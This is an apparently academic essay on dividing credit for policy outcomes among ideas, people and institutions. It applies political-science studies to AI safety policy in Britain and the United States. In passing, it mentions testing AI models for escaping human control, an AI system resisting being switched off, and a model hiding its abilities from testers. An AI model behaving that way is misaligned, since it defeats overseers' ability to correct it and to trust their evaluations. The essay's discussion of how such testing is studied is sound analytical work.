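Even with good records, it is difficult to assign ideas, people and institutions separate shares of the credit for a result, because the result may depend on having all three. Suppose a government can test AI models for signs of escaping human control only if it has a testing method, someone who knows how to apply it, and an agency with the authority and money to run the tests. It tests ten models a year with all three, but none if any one is missing.

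A natural way to measure a factor's contribution is to ask what would have happened without it. Removing any one of the method, the specialist and the agency reduces the number of tests from ten to zero. By this measure, the idea, the person and the institution each account for 100 percent of the tests, and their contributions add up to 300 percent.

Each figure correctly shows what would be lost without one factor, but all three count the same ten tests, so they are not shares of a total. Two people can therefore each credit the whole result to a different factor and both be right. If a campaigner says that Britain would not test for loss of control without the argument, and a journalist says that it would not do so without the people in post, they may not disagree about anything that happened.

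Before-and-after comparisons, which Haas recommends, tend to overstate the contribution of whatever arrived last. In the example, suppose the method existed by 2020, the agency opened in 2023, and the specialist arrived in 2024, when the tests began. Comparing the years before and after would attribute the tests entirely to the specialist. If she had been there from the start and the method had come last, the same comparison would have attributed them to the method.

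Researchers can still explain differences between countries. If two countries have the same method and similar agencies, but only one has a specialist, her presence explains why that country runs ten tests and the other runs none. This doesn't mean that specialists matter more than methods in general, because in another pair of countries, both with specialists, one might lack the method. Published arguments about AI risk were available to every government by 2023, so they may have been necessary everywhere, but they cannot explain why Britain acted on them sooner than other countries did.

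The total is 300 percent only if nothing can replace a missing factor. If the government could borrow staff from AI companies and test four models a year without its own specialist, her but-for contribution would be 60 percent and the total would be 260 percent. If two advisers are perfect substitutes, so that either alone would have persuaded the minister, removing one changes nothing. Each then has a contribution of zero, even though the minister would not have been persuaded if both had been absent. Something similar may be true of Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cyberattacks, since the National Security Agency had its own reasons to worry about hacking, whatever safety researchers said. Dividing the credit for a policy therefore requires knowing which factors were replaceable.

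### Ideas measured against interests

The best-known attempt by political scientists to isolate the effect of ideas is *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), edited by Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane. They start by assuming that power and interests explain a policy, and credit ideas only where that explanation falls short. They distinguish worldviews, principled beliefs and causal beliefs, and the last two correspond closely to the first two parts of Haas's definition.

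Goldstein and Keohane suggest that ideas affect policy in three ways. They can work as road maps, which show people who are unsure of their interests which actions will lead to which results. They can help people settle on one of several acceptable outcomes, as a chapter in their volume argues about the Single European Act of 1986. And they can become part of rules and organisations, which may then keep an idea in force after people have stopped believing it. This third route separates ideas from people more clearly than anything in Haas. For example, an agency could keep testing AI models for loss of control because its procedures require it, even if nobody on the staff still feared that outcome.

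The weakness of this approach is that it credits ideas with whatever other factors don't explain. A scholar who overlooks an economic motive will credit too much to ideas, and a sceptic can always suggest a motive that others have missed. Jacobsen (1995) finds that Goldstein and Keohane's book and Haas's special issue mostly use ideas to supplement other explanations. Campbell (2002), who reviewed the wider research on ideas and policy, thinks scholars need to specify better how ideas have their effects. He also notes that the older debate assumed either ideas or interests must be responsible, while newer work allows for both, which is more realistic but makes it harder to say how much each contributed.

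The end of the Cold War is a better case for studying the influence of ideas, because the Soviet leadership had several Western outlooks to choose from. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that ideas intervene between structural conditions and actors' interests. Economic decline and isolation might explain why Mikhail Gorbachev wanted change, but not why he chose "common security", the view that rivals can be safe only together. He could have adopted the harder bargaining style of the early Reagan years, or NATO's mixture of deterrence and limited cooperation.

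The idea's path is well documented. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought it to an international disarmament commission that former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme set up in 1980. The commission's Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. The commission published its report in 1982, and by February 1986 Gorbachev was saying that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. He later acknowledged how close his views were to those of European Social Democrats. Risse-Kappen grants that Gorbachev may have cited them to legitimize his own views, but still finds the similarity striking.

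Risse-Kappen then compares how these ideas fared in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States. West Germany responded to Gorbachev fastest and most warmly, and the United States took longest. He attributes much of the variation to domestic political structures, which affect how easily outsiders can reach leaders and how broad a coalition they then need. The ideas are roughly constant across the three countries while the institutions vary, but other things vary too. Common security was already part of mainstream thinking in West Germany and not in the United States, and West Germans lived on the likely battlefield. The comparison still shows that the same proposal can have quite different prospects in different political systems, as the pesticide studies also found.

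### Colleagues who disagree

Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, explains why tracing decisions and comparing countries tend not to convince sceptics. Scholars who trace a decision, among whom he includes Adler and Haas, argue that outside pressures left officials some choice and that beliefs decided it. A sceptic can reply that they underestimated the pressures. Tracing a single decision also gives little idea of what else might have happened. Comparing countries helps with that, but no two countries are similar enough for a scholar to attribute every difference between them to ideas. In his view, these methods can show that ideas matter to some degree, but not how much.

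His solution is to compare people in similar positions. He imagines two French diplomats in 1950 who have similar backgrounds and party sympathies and work in the same office of the foreign ministry. One thinks France needs a federation with Germany under a shared authority, and the other prefers an informal partnership with Britain. They face the same economic and military pressures, so those pressures cannot explain why they disagree. If similar pairs disagree throughout French politics, and keep disagreeing while the government makes its decisions, then ideas must account for the range of views between them. He also checks that neither person gains anything, such as a promotion, by disagreeing.

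Parsons argues that individual leaders' opinions could matter in France because coalitions did not force every leader towards the same policy. Elites were split three ways over Europe, across party, ministry and industry lines, so no option had a majority of its own. A leader who controlled the agenda could build a majority for any of the three, often by offering concessions on other subjects. French leaders held office because of other issues, so they could act on their own views about Europe. Parsons concludes that the leaders who chose the European Economic Community, the forerunner of today's European Union, had different ideas about Europe from their own political and regional allies.

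He answers "how much" with a range of outcomes rather than a percentage. Ideas account for the difference between the strong institutions of 1958 and the looser arrangements that France could otherwise have demanded. He also notes that his method probably understates the effect of ideas, because colleagues share many beliefs that they never debate.

Parsons separates ideas from interests better than Haas does, but he does not separate them from institutions. The leaders' vision of Europe mattered because they could set the agenda, and a junior diplomat with the same vision would have changed nothing. In the case Parsons studies, the idea and the position of power were both necessary, as in the example of the ten tests.

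AI policy offers a few pairs of this kind, though none as close as the two diplomats. Trump's advisers disagreed in 2026 about how far to regulate AI, but they held different jobs, and a Treasury secretary has reasons to fear attacks on banks that a technology adviser may not share. The scientists Bengio and LeCun are closer in background, but LeCun worked for Meta for much of this period, so their interests differed as well as their ideas. Democrats in California split over SB 1047, and legislators from similar districts who voted differently would make a better comparison, provided their donors were also similar.

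### How economists influence governments that ignore them

*Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), by the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman, distinguishes three sources of economists' influence. Economists have professional authority, which makes people take their statements seriously. They hold institutional positions in central banks, ministries and advisory councils. Their work also forms part of what the paper calls the cognitive infrastructure of policymaking, meaning the styles of reasoning and practical tools that officials use whether or not an economist is present. The paper uses this distinction to explain how economists, who often complain that politicians ignore their advice, and people who complain that economists run everything can both have a point.

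The last of these explains how a profession can matter even when its advice is ignored. In a summary for OUPblog, Hirschman and Berman say that officials have come to see, for example, education as an investment in human capital, science as a source of productive innovations, and the environment as a set of services. A politician can reject every recommendation economists make about schools and still judge schools by what their graduates earn.

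These categories correspond fairly well to people, institutions and ideas, but they are more useful than a plain list of the three because each leaves its own kind of evidence. Surveys and invitations are evidence of authority, staff lists are evidence of position, and official forms, statistics and vocabulary are evidence of infrastructure. One can also grow while another shrinks, which lets a researcher see which one a policy follows.

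The AI safety community has real but disputed professional authority, because equally eminent scientists reject its main warning. Its institutional position strengthened in 2023 and weakened in the United States in 2025, but proved more durable in Britain. Its cognitive infrastructure includes the category of the frontier model, the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and the word "alignment".

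The American record from 2025 to 2026 is the most useful evidence because safety researchers lost allies in office, yet the renamed AI Safety Institute went on testing models, and in 2026 the White House asked companies to monitor their models' alignment. This suggests that tools and vocabulary can outlast the appointments that helped to introduce them. A simpler explanation is that the people who spread the idea of alignment had moved to the AI companies and brought the word to the White House from there.

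This infrastructure is also much less developed in AI safety than in economics. Governments have published national accounts for generations, and many officials studied economics at university. Officials have used AI safety's tools for only a few years, and Trump's 2026 order has already dropped the computing-power threshold that Biden's order relied on. The threshold is not yet part of how officials think, since a new administration could drop it so easily.

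One could test the infrastructure explanation by looking at people with no connection to the community. If a procurement officer at a transport ministry, unprompted, asks suppliers whether an AI system might resist being switched off, the idea has influence without the people who first promoted it. If the question appears only in agencies that employ safety researchers, its influence still depends on the people.

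### Comparisons that change one channel at a time

Given the arithmetic of the ten tests, it may help to compare cases that differ in only one respect. Some possible comparisons already exist in AI policy, and researchers could create others.

| What changes | What stays nearly the same | Comparison in AI safety | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The post and the employer | Officials of the same rank in one agency who disagree about loss of control | Few officials will record their disagreement |
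| The messenger | The argument and the audience | Legislators who hear the same briefing from a campaigner or from a well-known scientist | It measures opinions, which may not affect votes |
| The post | The person and her beliefs | A researcher's influence before and after she leaves a government institute | People often leave because policy has already changed |
| The government | The person and her beliefs | Paul Christiano as an adviser in Britain and as a head of safety in the United States | The jobs and the politics also differed |
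| The staff | The agency and its procedures | What an institute tests for after most of its founders have gone | New staff may share the founders' training |

The messenger comparison is the most practical, because a researcher could assign the messengers at random. ControlAI has briefed 140 lawmakers on extinction risk. If a similar group sent a campaigner to half of its meetings and a professor of computer science to the other half, with the same script, any difference in the response would be due to the speaker. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Dunlop describes a study of legal scholars by Frans van Waarden and Michaela Drahos which found that a statement's influence depended on who in the community made it. But a lawmaker who is more impressed by the professor might still vote with her party.

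Haas asks whether officials who form alliances across borders get their aims from their current roles or from beliefs they held before, which they would probably keep pursuing after they left. Following people as they change jobs addresses this question. Haas also cites research on professionals inside government agencies, whose sympathy for an agency's mission depends partly on their training and personal views, not only on "where they sit". For AI safety, one could compare what the staff of the American institute published before, during and after their time there. If their arguments stayed the same but officials stopped acting on them after they left, much of their influence probably came from the post. If their arguments changed with each employer, the institutions were influencing the ideas.

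Even if these comparisons succeed, they will not show what share of policy influence comes from ideas, people or institutions. Randomly assigning messengers might show that a professor persuades twice as many lawmakers as a campaigner, but that result would apply only to that argument, in that legislature, at that time. After an incident like the hacking attacks of 2026, lawmakers might listen to a campaigner as readily as to a professor.

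The hardest case to find is an agency with skilled staff and authority but without the community's beliefs. Haas had no such case in the Mediterranean, so he could not separate the effect of the ecologists' posts from that of their outlook. Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency, which has its own hacking experts, may be one. If the order's cyberattack test closely resembles those that safety researchers designed, governments could probably have developed such tests without the community. If the test leaves out behaviour such as a model hiding its abilities from testers, that would be some evidence that the community's ideas add something that technical skill and authority do not. The order classifies the test, however, so outsiders may not be able to check.
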